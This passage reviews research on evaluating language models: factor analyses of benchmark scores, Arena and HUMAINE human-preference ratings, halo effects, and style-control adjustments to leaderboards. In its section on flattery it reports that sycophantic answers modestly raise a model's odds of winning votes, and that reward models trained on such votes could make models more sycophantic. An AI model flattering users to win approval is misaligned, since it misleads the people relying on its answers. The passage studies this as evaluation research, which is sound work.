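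The researchers checked how much their overall result depended on any one model. They averaged each model's eight factor scores and found a correlation of 0.73 between this average and the Arena ratings. They then recalculated the correlation 13 times, leaving out a different model each time, and it stayed near 0.72. This rules out a result driven by one unusual model. But any two of the 13 calculations share at least 11 models, so the check provides little evidence about what the correlation would be for 13 different models.

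### The "entailment and bias" factor

The correlation of −0.81 is unlikely to be due to chance, so its meaning matters more than its precision. Only one of the factor's five main tasks concerns bias, although the factor's name suggests a model that reasons carefully and avoids stereotypes. That task is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, and it accounts for less than a fifth of the five tasks' combined squared loadings. Two of the other tasks test whether a model can tell if one sentence supports another, and the remaining two cover grammar and academic knowledge.

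BBQ on its own has a correlation of −0.76 with Arena ratings, so the claim about bias does not depend entirely on the factor's name. But RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, has an even stronger negative correlation, −0.83, and voters have no obvious reason to object to a model being good at that. WNLI, which also uses pairs of short sentences and comes from the same collection of tests, has a positive correlation of 0.77. MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, has a correlation of −0.12, although we would normally expect knowledgeable models to please voters.

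Voters may rank the models at the top of this factor low because their answers are worse in general, regardless of how they handle bias. Maimon and colleagues name Falcon-7B-Instruct and two versions of Koala, small models from 2023, as the top scorers. They think these models were trained on many similar questions.

Answer format may also play a part. The researchers kept a model if at least half of its outputs on the test examples were valid, so a chatty model that explains its reasoning when the task calls for a single label could lose marks and still please voters. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because judging film reviews also calls for a label, and scores on that task have a correlation of 0.86 with Arena ratings. The factor analysis cannot separate these possibilities from a genuine dislike of caution.

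Other research casts doubt on whether BBQ measures caution at all. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed a different set of models and found that BBQ loaded on the same factor as mathematics, which they named reasoning. They suggest that a model does well on BBQ by working out the answer from the question instead of relying on stored associations. If that is right, BBQ can reflect reasoning in one sample of models and something quite different in another.

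To find out whether voters punish caution, researchers would need to compare cautious and less cautious answers to the same prompts and see which ones people choose. Maimon and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with their ratings but did not examine the answers that voters saw.

### A plain average does better

The average of the eight factor scores correlates with Arena ratings at 0.73. A plain average of all the task scores correlates at about 0.86. HotpotQA, a single task whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, correlates at about 0.97.

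Picking the best of 44 tasks exaggerates its correlation with Arena. Even if none of the tasks were related to Arena, the best correlation among 13 models would probably be around 0.6, far below the observed 0.97. Maimon and colleagues conclude that a narrow group of tasks drives Arena's rankings, particularly short reasoning and questions that combine several facts. But HotpotQA may simply be a good measure of general ability in these models. DeepSeek-R1 also graded the HotpotQA answers, and its grades may reflect some of the same preferences as Arena votes.

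The average of the factors does worse partly because it weights all eight equally. The general language understanding factor has loadings around 0.8 on many tasks, while the social and ethical judgement factor barely explains scores even on the task that loads most strongly on it.

The direction of a factor can also be arbitrary. The social and ethical judgement factor loads positively on toxic comments and exam questions, and about as strongly, but negatively, on news summaries and mixed reasoning tasks. The factor would fit the data equally well with all its signs reversed. It might then have been called something like "summarisation and reasoning", and its correlation with Arena would be −0.39 instead of 0.39.

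This also affects the researchers' case for factor analysis over principal components. As evidence, they report that the average of the principal components correlates with Arena at only 0.28. But the sign of each component is arbitrary too, and the average gives the smallest component as much weight as the largest. The first component alone would be a fairer comparison, since it usually captures most of what the tasks have in common. The general argument for factor analysis still holds, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.28 adds little support.

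### Three factors, then one

Other studies find different numbers of factors, depending partly on which models and tasks they include. Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks. They found that three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. These were comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards, which the researchers expected with so few models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar results.

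Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models. They expected the results of 12 tests to reflect four abilities known from research on human intelligence, such as quantitative knowledge and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but the results did not fit that structure.

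A factor analysis of language models' benchmark scores found one dominant general factor, which explained about 66% of the variation, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. In people, tests of different mental abilities typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variation. The researchers warn that their tests were narrower than a full human intelligence test and included no spatial tasks, which probably made the general factor look somewhat stronger.

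More recent studies have similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied principal axis factoring, the method Maimon and colleagues used, to the scores of 156 newer models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first principal component explains 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many* (2026), which covers leading models, it explains 79%.

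These percentages are not directly comparable. In the earlier example of three tests, the principal component accounted for 76% of the variation, while the underlying factor explained 65%. Some studies also report a factor's share of only the common variation, which excludes anything specific to a single test. That share would be 100% in the example. *One Capability or Many* reports both kinds of figure, and the first of its three factors accounts for 74.5% of the common variation. Whichever measure they use, these studies find that models good at one of the usual benchmarks tend to be good at the others.

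Varimax may explain much of the apparent conflict with Maimon and colleagues, since it splits general ability into separate skills as far as the data allow. Similar data can therefore be described either as eight uncorrelated skills or as one general ability with some narrower ones beneath it. Maimon and colleagues also used more varied tasks.

### What the general factor might be

A general factor shows that test scores are correlated, but not why. The simplest explanation is model size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and scores on their general factor, with the biggest gains among small models.

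Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult questions. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variation, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor. Kearns argues that such a factor is largely a stand-in for size. In an alternative analysis that includes size as a cause of ability, three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation.

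Kearns's alternative also rescales the scores, because progress on a test typically follows an S-shaped curve, slow near the bottom and top and faster in between. With the rescaling but no information about size, the three shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with both. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the rescaling. Rescaling does not always split the dominant factor, since a similar rescaling in *One Capability or Many* made it slightly stronger.

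Model size explains only part of the agreement between tests. After Kearns removed the estimated effect of size from each set of questions, the average correlation between the sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Better training data and methods could explain some of the rest, since they may improve many abilities at once.

### How much a general factor leaves room for

The general factor suggests that most abilities rise together, which is the best argument against the claim that Arena hides large differences in ability. The correlation of about 0.86 between Arena ratings and the plain average of 44 tasks fits this view. Someone who needs a model for medical questions, programming and summaries will usually do better with one from the top of the leaderboard than with one from the bottom.

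The reply is weaker for a choice between two similar models. If a general factor explains 75% of the variation in a test's scores, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation half that of the scores. Two models with the same general ability would then typically differ on that test by about 0.7 of its standard deviation. Some of this would be measurement error, but a real difference of that size would matter to anyone who depended on the skill being tested.

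The general factor also explains a smaller share of the variation when the models are close in ability. Suppose we keep only models whose general ability has a quarter of the full sample's standard deviation, while their specific strengths vary as much as before. The general factor's share falls from 75% to about 16%. People choosing among the top few models on Arena may face a similar situation. However, *One Capability or Many* still finds a dominant factor among leading models, so the actual fall may be much smaller.

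Some abilities seem to lie largely outside the general factor even across the full range of models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But their scores on picture puzzles, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, that figure is very uncertain.

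These studies mostly concern tests with correct answers. They give good reason to expect that a model strong in science will also be strong in programming, but much less reason to expect that it will admit mistakes, resist flattering the user or stay within its instructions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three factors were needed to describe 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, and that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation.

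Many behaviours never enter such an analysis. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of labelled concepts. They then checked how often ten common benchmarks activated each concept. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play was among the least covered.

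Training that improves one ability can weaken another. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on predicting ordinary text.

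## Factor analysis of what raters perceive

A factor analysis of benchmark results describes what models can do, because benchmarks have answer keys. When applied to people's ratings, it shows how many separate qualities the raters can tell apart. A rater who can't distinguish a model's reasoning from its manner will give both much the same mark, so asking about them separately adds little.

HUMAINE, a project that ranks models on several qualities at once, started with this problem. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe a pilot used to choose the questions and a main study that used them to rank 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which recruits people for research and sells access to them. Prolific's *For gaps that automation can't fix* advertises its pool of more than 300,000 participants to AI developers. The company therefore benefits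 if developers conclude that leaderboards like Arena rely on the wrong raters, although it has released its ratings for others to check.

### Thirty scales in the pilot

The pilot had 514 participants, who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals around a dietary restriction, following up a job application and learning about day trading. They used a different model for each task, exchanged at least four messages with it and then rated it on 30 scales, including accuracy, memory for context, tone, transparency and cultural awareness.

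Four factors had eigenvalues above 1, meaning each explained more variation than a single scale does. The four-factor analysis was more stable than those with three or five factors, which gave the impossible result of explaining more than 100% of the variation in some scales.

Petrova and colleagues also tested a structure they had specified in advance, with five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. Some of the estimated correlations between these factors were above 1, including 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning.

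A real correlation cannot exceed 1, but this kind of estimate can. It is roughly the average correlation between scales from different factors, divided by the average correlation between scales within the same factor. Suppose the effectiveness scales correlate with each other at 0.80, as do the reasoning scales, and an effectiveness scale correlates with a reasoning scale at 0.805. The estimate is then 0.805/0.80, or about 1.006. Ratings on the effectiveness scales would correlate with ratings on the reasoning scales at least as strongly as with each other, leaving no statistical grounds for treating the two as separate qualities.

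Petrova and colleagues concluded that raters perceived effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness as nearly a single quality, and trust and safety as somewhat separate. They still kept adaptiveness as a separate dimension in their final list of four because they wanted categories that were useful as well as statistically defensible, so the list is partly a design decision.

| Dimension | Scales | Alpha | Average correlation this implies |
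|---|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 | 0.80 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 | 0.80 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 | 0.58 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 | 0.61 |

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed a similar pattern in ratings of people. Raters seemed to judge a person as generally good or poor, and this impression influenced their marks for every quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect. In the pilot, a rater who liked a meal plan might have given the model high marks for accuracy without checking the facts.

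A halo effect could explain the pilot's correlations, but they have other possible causes. Good answers may be both effective and well reasoned, just as models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some raters also give generous ratings for everything, which raises every correlation. Petrova and colleagues used a statistical model to turn the ratings into nationally representative estimates, but they do not say whether the factor analysis used these estimates or the raw ratings. The model smooths the ratings, and smoothed figures usually correlate more strongly. Researchers could test for a halo effect directly by making one quality worse, for example by adding factual errors, and checking whether the ratings for tone fall too.

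The high values of alpha in the table do not count against a halo effect. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a group of scales varies together. If there are k scales with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Eight scales with an average correlation of 0.80 have an alpha of 0.97. A halo effect raises the correlations between scales, so it also raises alpha. Suppose a general impression makes every pair of the 30 scales correlate at 0.6. Any eight of them would then have an alpha of 0.92, about the same as the trust dimension's, even if the eight included speed, empathy and memory for context.

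Alpha also rises with the number of scales. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, gives an example in which 18 items measure three unrelated things but still have an alpha of 0.64. It advises being suspicious of any alpha above 0.90, because the items may be near-duplicates. The alphas for three of the four HUMAINE dimensions exceed that value.

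Agreement between raters would not rule out halo effects either, because raters can share the same general impression. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well about staff, but their ratings still showed halo effects.

### Comparing 28 models

In the main study, 23,404 participants in the UK or the US each chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models at once, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or declared a tie on each of the four dimensions, and then overall. The median conversation had six turns, compared with an average of 1.3 in Arena's early data. The study collected 119,890 judgements. The ranking model allowed for ties, estimated separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match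 census figures.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. At the time it ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks. Other models' positions depended on the question. xAI's Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for both communication and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second for fluidity, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. Petrova and colleagues rank Gemini first for communication in one passage and DeepSeek V3 first in another.

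Some of these differences may be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the larger ones suggest that any halo effect was incomplete, because the five rankings would have been nearly identical if people had copied their overall verdict into every answer.

The tie rates are stronger evidence of this. People declared a tie on the overall winner in only 10% of comparisons. The rate was between 17% and 20% for communication, depending on age, and between 32% and 39% for task performance. It was 65% for trust, ethics and safety.

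So in at least 55% of comparisons (65% minus 10%), people saw no difference in trust, ethics or safety but still chose an overall winner, based on something else.

### Why 65% of trust comparisons were ties

The models may really have been about equally trustworthy. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzed 134 models and found that they differ on safety benchmarks, but two models that differ on dangerous requests may behave identically in a conversation about football. The study also paired models whose results were hardest to predict, which makes ties more likely, but this cannot explain the gap because the same pairs tied on the overall winner only 10% of the time.

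Petrova and colleagues suspect that most of the conversations never tested the quality. A request for a recipe, for example, gives a model few opportunities to behave unethically. When they had another language model, GPT-4.1, classify the transcripts, it labeled about 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information and 10.5% as requests for personal advice. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sports, technology and cooking.

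This explanation works well for ethics and safety, but less well for reliability, which the study counted as part of the same dimension. Every request for information tests whether the answer is reliable, but raters may not be able to tell whether it is. Comparing two answers for reliability means checking facts, which the study did not ask participants to do. The median participant spent about 15 minutes on the whole task. If both answers sound plausible and the rater hasn't checked them, "tie" is a reasonable response, even if one of them is wrong.

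All three explanations can be partly true, and the tie rate is not enough to determine how much each contributes. Petrova and colleagues propose a follow-up with sensitive topics and high-stakes advice to test whether ties become less common when the conversation calls for trust. To find out whether raters miss real differences, researchers would also need pairs in which they know one answer is less reliable. If raters still declared a tie on those pairs, neither the models nor the topics could explain it.

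### How far individual choices can be predicted

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* extends the analysis to 51 models and 50,769 votes that picked a winner, collected up to June 2026. It again finds signs of a halo effect, since a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings people give.

Individual votes are more varied than that figure suggests. In about 42% of decisive votes, no dimension favoured the losing model and at most one was a tie. In another 41%, some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one dimension favoured the losing model. Votes that went against the rater's own judgement of trust were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. This supports the idea that people consider trust separately when the subject calls for it, but does not show that they judge it correctly.

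Prolific also tried to predict which model a person would choose from the conversations alone. Its best predictors used measures such as length, hedging, flattery and a language model's quality scores, and they were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner changed the accuracy by only about a point, as did giving it the rater's own past explanations. Prolific also had a language model propose reasons for the choices, then turned these into new measures. When Prolific applied them without knowing which model had won, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

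The measures don't account for 34% of choices, partly because many comparisons were close. The measured gap in quality was more than twice as large in the easy cases as in the hard ones. Prolific does not claim that these choices are random. People might be responding consistently to something the measures miss, or they might choose differently if asked again. Distinguishing these possibilities would require showing the same people the same comparisons twice, which the company plans to do.

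Prolific thinks the match between 65% of the variance and 66% accuracy is probably not a coincidence, but it is weak evidence of a common cause because the two numbers are on different scales. A factor with no explanatory power accounts for 0% of the variance, while random guessing is right half the time.

### Flattery and the difference between ranking and training

In the same data, Prolific found that voters chose a more effective answer that did not rely on length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as they chose a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. This is good evidence that voters don't simply reward padding and praise, although language models, not people, scored the answers for effectiveness and flattery.

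Sycophancy still helped answers win, with each standard deviation by which an answer was more sycophantic than its rival multiplying its odds of winning by 1.33. Much of this effect came from differences in sycophancy between weaker and stronger models, so Prolific also estimated it with each model's overall strength held fixed. The multiplier fell to 1.12, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 53%. The same calculation for effectiveness gave a multiplier of 1.28, which would raise it to 56%. Answers with better-calibrated confidence did slightly worse, with a multiplier of 0.91.

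Removing the estimated effects of flattery, length and unsupported confidence hardly changed the leaderboard, and the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. But a small advantage for flattery could matter much more in training, because reward models would learn it. If every developer trained on such votes, all their models could become more sycophantic. A leaderboard would not show the change, since it measures only differences between models. Prolific had found no sign of this by June 2026, and newer models in its data were no more sycophantic than older ones.

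Prolific sells studies of "taste", its term for the ability to recognise a good answer, which it distinguishes from preference. In *Not every gap in your model needs the same kind of human*, it tells potential customers that pairwise votes reward confidence and length. Its own analysis supports the claim about confidence but contradicts the one about length, since only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the two.

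### Disagreement by age and country

In the original study, age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people. Older participants also declared ties on the overall winner more often (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

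Sampling error can change models' ranks, especially when their scores are close, but it should also do so when raters are grouped by politics or ethnicity. The larger shifts between age groups are therefore unlikely to come from sampling error alone. Arena does not use a representative sample, so its ranking partly reflects its visitors' ages.

In the later report, demographics explain about 1% of how engaged raters were, which Prolific measured by the length of their optional comments. The headline claim describes this as 1% of how people judge, which makes the report seem to say the opposite. Other evidence in the report is more relevant. For example, whether all of a person's ratings pointed the same way had almost no relationship with age, country, education or ethnicity.

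A difference between groups can be too weak to predict individual votes but still change a model's rank noticeably. Suppose one group prefers a model to its rival 52% of the time, while another group is evenly split. Knowing someone's group would barely help predict their vote. But a 52% win rate corresponds to a 14-point lead on Arena's scale, where only 22 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026. Prolific reports similar shifts in rank between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US on average, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

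### Disagreement by language

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026) looked for similar differences in about 89,000 decisive Arena votes across 116 languages. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each language, language family and combination of language and task that had at least 50 votes. The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places across language families. Grok 4, third overall, came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

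They argue that the overall ranking mixes groups with coherent but conflicting preferences. As evidence, they calculate that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning each is offset by another voter's opposite choice between the same two models (their abstract says nearly two-thirds). But votes can cancel without conflicting groups. If every voter had the same 64% chance of preferring model A to model B, A would get about 64 of 100 votes and B about 36. B's 36 votes would cancel 36 of A's, so about 72% of the votes would cancel.

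Moondra and colleagues also report that the top 50 models were nearly indistinguishable, with the first beating the fiftieth only 53% of the time. The 53% figure comes from a non-standard conversion of scores to probabilities. On Arena's scale, the 50-point gap they cite corresponds to a 57% win rate, which is still modest.

The researchers' rankings for individual languages have much wider gaps between models, which they interpret as stronger agreement within each language. Small samples would also widen the gaps. With 50 votes among 52 models, each model appears about twice on average, and if it wins both times, Bradley–Terry can push its score up almost without limit. The researchers then tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so this overfitting would look like accuracy. The gaps were narrower when they grouped votes at random or by hour, which is evidence for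 a real language effect, provided those groups were equally small.

A related problem affects their finding that five rankings can cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings gave its winner a high enough chance of winning. But two exactly opposite rankings with wide gaps would cover almost every vote, even if people had voted at random. Testing the rankings on new votes, using the voter's language to choose the ranking, would be much more informative.

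The differences between languages are probably real, if only because models write some languages better than others. A model might rank low in Arabic because it writes Arabic poorly, even if Arabic speakers want the same things from a chatbot as other people do. Someone choosing a model for Arabic-speaking customers needs to know about the low rank whatever its cause. An overall score tends to hide it because, much like the Borda count, the score follows average win rates across all the votes.

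### Leaderboards that let users set the weights

One remedy for an overall ranking that reflects the wrong mix of prompts is to let readers choose the mix. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena judgements from April to July 2025 into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader ones. They built a tool that lets users select topics, give some double weight and see the models re-ranked.

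About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, so the overall ranking leans towards what programmers want. Choosing other topics can change the ranking a lot. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax M1 rose from nineteenth overall to first in mathematics.

Ten people tried the tool, most of them professionals who work with AI. One was choosing a model for teaching mathematics and kept only high school and early undergraduate topics. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it was based on very few votes. The tool helped participants connect the ranking with their own needs, but the study was too small to show whether using it leads to better choices.

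Changing the weights cannot add information that the votes lack. Jung and colleagues used two language models to mark responses to mathematics problems with definite answers. When one response was correct and the other was wrong, the correct one won only 74% of the time. Giving mathematics more weight also gives those mistakes more weight. A law firm that counted only legal prompts would have the same problem if voters had not checked for invented court cases.

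Jung and colleagues acknowledge that some topics need measures other than votes, such as correctness for mathematics. They point to Dynaboard, a 2021 platform that lets users set weights for accuracy, robustness and efficiency. Because Dynaboard measures each quality separately, users can give more weight to one that voters overlook.

### Combining human votes with automated ratings

Ranking models on narrow topics also takes many votes. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, reduce the number by adding ratings from language models. They arrange the scores in a three-way table of models, prompts and raters, and use a method called tensor factorisation to explain it through a small number of skills:

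score = sum over skills of (model's ability × prompt's demand × rater's sensitivity)

The method first estimates the models' abilities and the prompts' demands from large numbers of automated ratings. It then holds these estimates fixed and uses a much smaller number of human judgements to estimate how sensitive people are to each skill. Together, the estimates predict how people would judge every model on every prompt, including combinations nobody has rated.

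On two benchmarks, one for text and one for images, 10% of the human judgements were enough to tell some models apart within individual categories. On nearly 5,000 Arena votes between ten models, the method predicted people's choices better than methods that used human votes alone. It also estimated that Llama 3.3 70B was better than the generally much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the method tests each prompt separately and its margins of error can be too narrow.

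Whether this can reveal a quality that voters miss depends on the last term in the formula. Suppose there are two skills, clarity and accurate citations, and a legal prompt demands 0.5 of the first and 1.0 of the second. Two models both have a clarity of 0.9, but their citation accuracy is 0.2 and 0.9. An automated rater that checks citations has sensitivities of 0.3 for clarity and 1.0 for accuracy. Human voters have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0. The scores are then:

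| Model | Automated rater | Human voters |
|---|---|---|
| Poor citations | 0.335 | 0.45 |
| Good citations | 1.035 | 0.45 |

The method correctly predicts that people will rate the models equally. The difference in citations appears only in the automated rater's column, because that rater checked the citations. A developer who cares about citations could use that column directly, but would need to know how accurate the automated rater is. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend skipping their method when a program can verify the answer, for example by running code against tests.

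## Statistical studies of real votes

When people rate accuracy, tone and trust separately, their ratings tend to be correlated. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring features of the answers directly. A program counts the words, headings and bold phrases in each answer, a language model labels its tone, and a regression estimates how strongly each feature is associated with winning. Voters don't have to rate each quality separately, so researchers can apply the method to hundreds of thousands of existing comparisons.

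### Adding style to the ranking model

The usual approach adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ − …))

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, such as length, and each w is a weight showing how strongly that difference is associated with winning. A computer estimates the scores and weights together from the votes. If every weight is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

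Suppose voters like the content of two models' answers equally, but one model writes longer answers and wins 56% of the comparisons between them. Ordinary Bradley–Terry puts that model about 42 points ahead on Arena's scale. With a length term added, the formula can attribute the whole lead to length and give the models equal scores. This works only because the gap in length varies from prompt to prompt. If the gap were always the same, the votes could not show whether the model won because of length or something else.

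Arena introduced a version of this method, called style control, in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which opens by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. They measured length, headings, bold phrases and lists, and divided the difference between the two answers on each feature by their total. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020). They then standardized all four features, so each weight below is for a difference of one standard deviation.

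| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A weight of 0.249 means that if two models have equal scores, an answer longer than its rival by one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time. Lists seem to matter much more when the formula ignores length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

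With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok 2 mini from sixth to eighteenth (several models shared sixth place). Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

Length had the largest weight, but adjusting for formatting moved some models further. Claude 3 Opus rose to fourteenth after adjusting for length alone and to eighth after adjusting for formatting alone. How far a model moves depends on the weights and on how much its style differs from other models' styles.

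### How Arena uses style control now

Style control seems to have become the default on most of Arena's leaderboards. In August 2025, Arena switched its Search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This implies that other leaderboards were using style control. In July 2026, Arena was publishing both raw and style-controlled versions of its text ranking. Arena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style weights were fairly stable in votes up to July 2025.

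Arena has used the same technique to correct other problems. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. A May entry in the *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect. Few people would object to removing the effect of screen position, since it has nothing to do with an answer's quality. Whether to remove the effect of length is harder to judge, because a longer answer may be better.

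In April 2025, Arena also tried adjusting its ranking for emoji and tone. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask the chatbot to make fun of them. Grok 3 fell in the adjusted ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. The win rates by tone do not account for which model wrote each answer, so positive answers may win partly because strong models tend to write them.

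### What goes with winning on a French arena

Compar:IA is a public arena run by the French government, where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote, much as on Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 decisive votes cast there in French and ranked 116 models. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, using only the text each voter could see when voting.

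The vocabulary measure was the average share of distinct words across every run of 50 consecutive words in an answer. A run with 40 distinct words would score 0.8. Calculating the share over the whole answer instead would penalise length, because common words recur more often as a text grows.

Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. In the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, a gap of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting. Adding length and language reduced this to 11%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. The corresponding figures were 17% for vocabulary and 8% for length. Lists had no clear link with winning once the regression included the other features. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid interpreting the vocabulary result as a preference for rich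 language, since technical terms would also raise the measure.

The links were much stronger when the regression ignored which model wrote each answer:

| Feature | Change in odds, ignoring the model | Change in odds, allowing for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Varied vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

The first column mixes two patterns. Some models use a lot of bold text and also win often, and any given model may do better when it uses more bold text than usual. Giving each model its own score removes the first pattern. The association between sentence length and winning then almost disappears, so popular models tend to write longer sentences, but sentence length does little to predict which answer wins once we know which models wrote the answers.

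Bold text was also more weakly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the formatting-only analysis, a gap of one standard deviation in bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7% higher odds after two or more. The association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps bold text makes an answer's structure easy to see, and this matters less once voters have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But voters choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits. Since 89% of the votes came after a single question, the overall result mostly describes quick comparisons.

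The link between formatting and winning also varied by task. Bold text was associated with winning in every task group except translation, where emphasis has no obvious purpose. Code blocks were associated with winning on programming requests and with losing on writing requests. These estimates are rough because a simple keyword search sorted the prompts into the nine task groups, but they suggest that giving a feature one weight across all prompts can hide opposite effects.

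### Whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate

Adjusting for every measured feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies a simpler adjustment by default, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Treating GPT-5.3's rise as proof that the adjustment works assumes that GPT-5.3 should come first. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. The table shows the rank correlations.

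| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
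| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks. None of these changes was statistically clear, and the seven comparisons overlap because many models appear in several of them. But there is no sign of the improvement we would expect if style control mainly removed a distraction. The comparison also left out the most dramatic cases, because neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium had a matching entry in the Epoch index.

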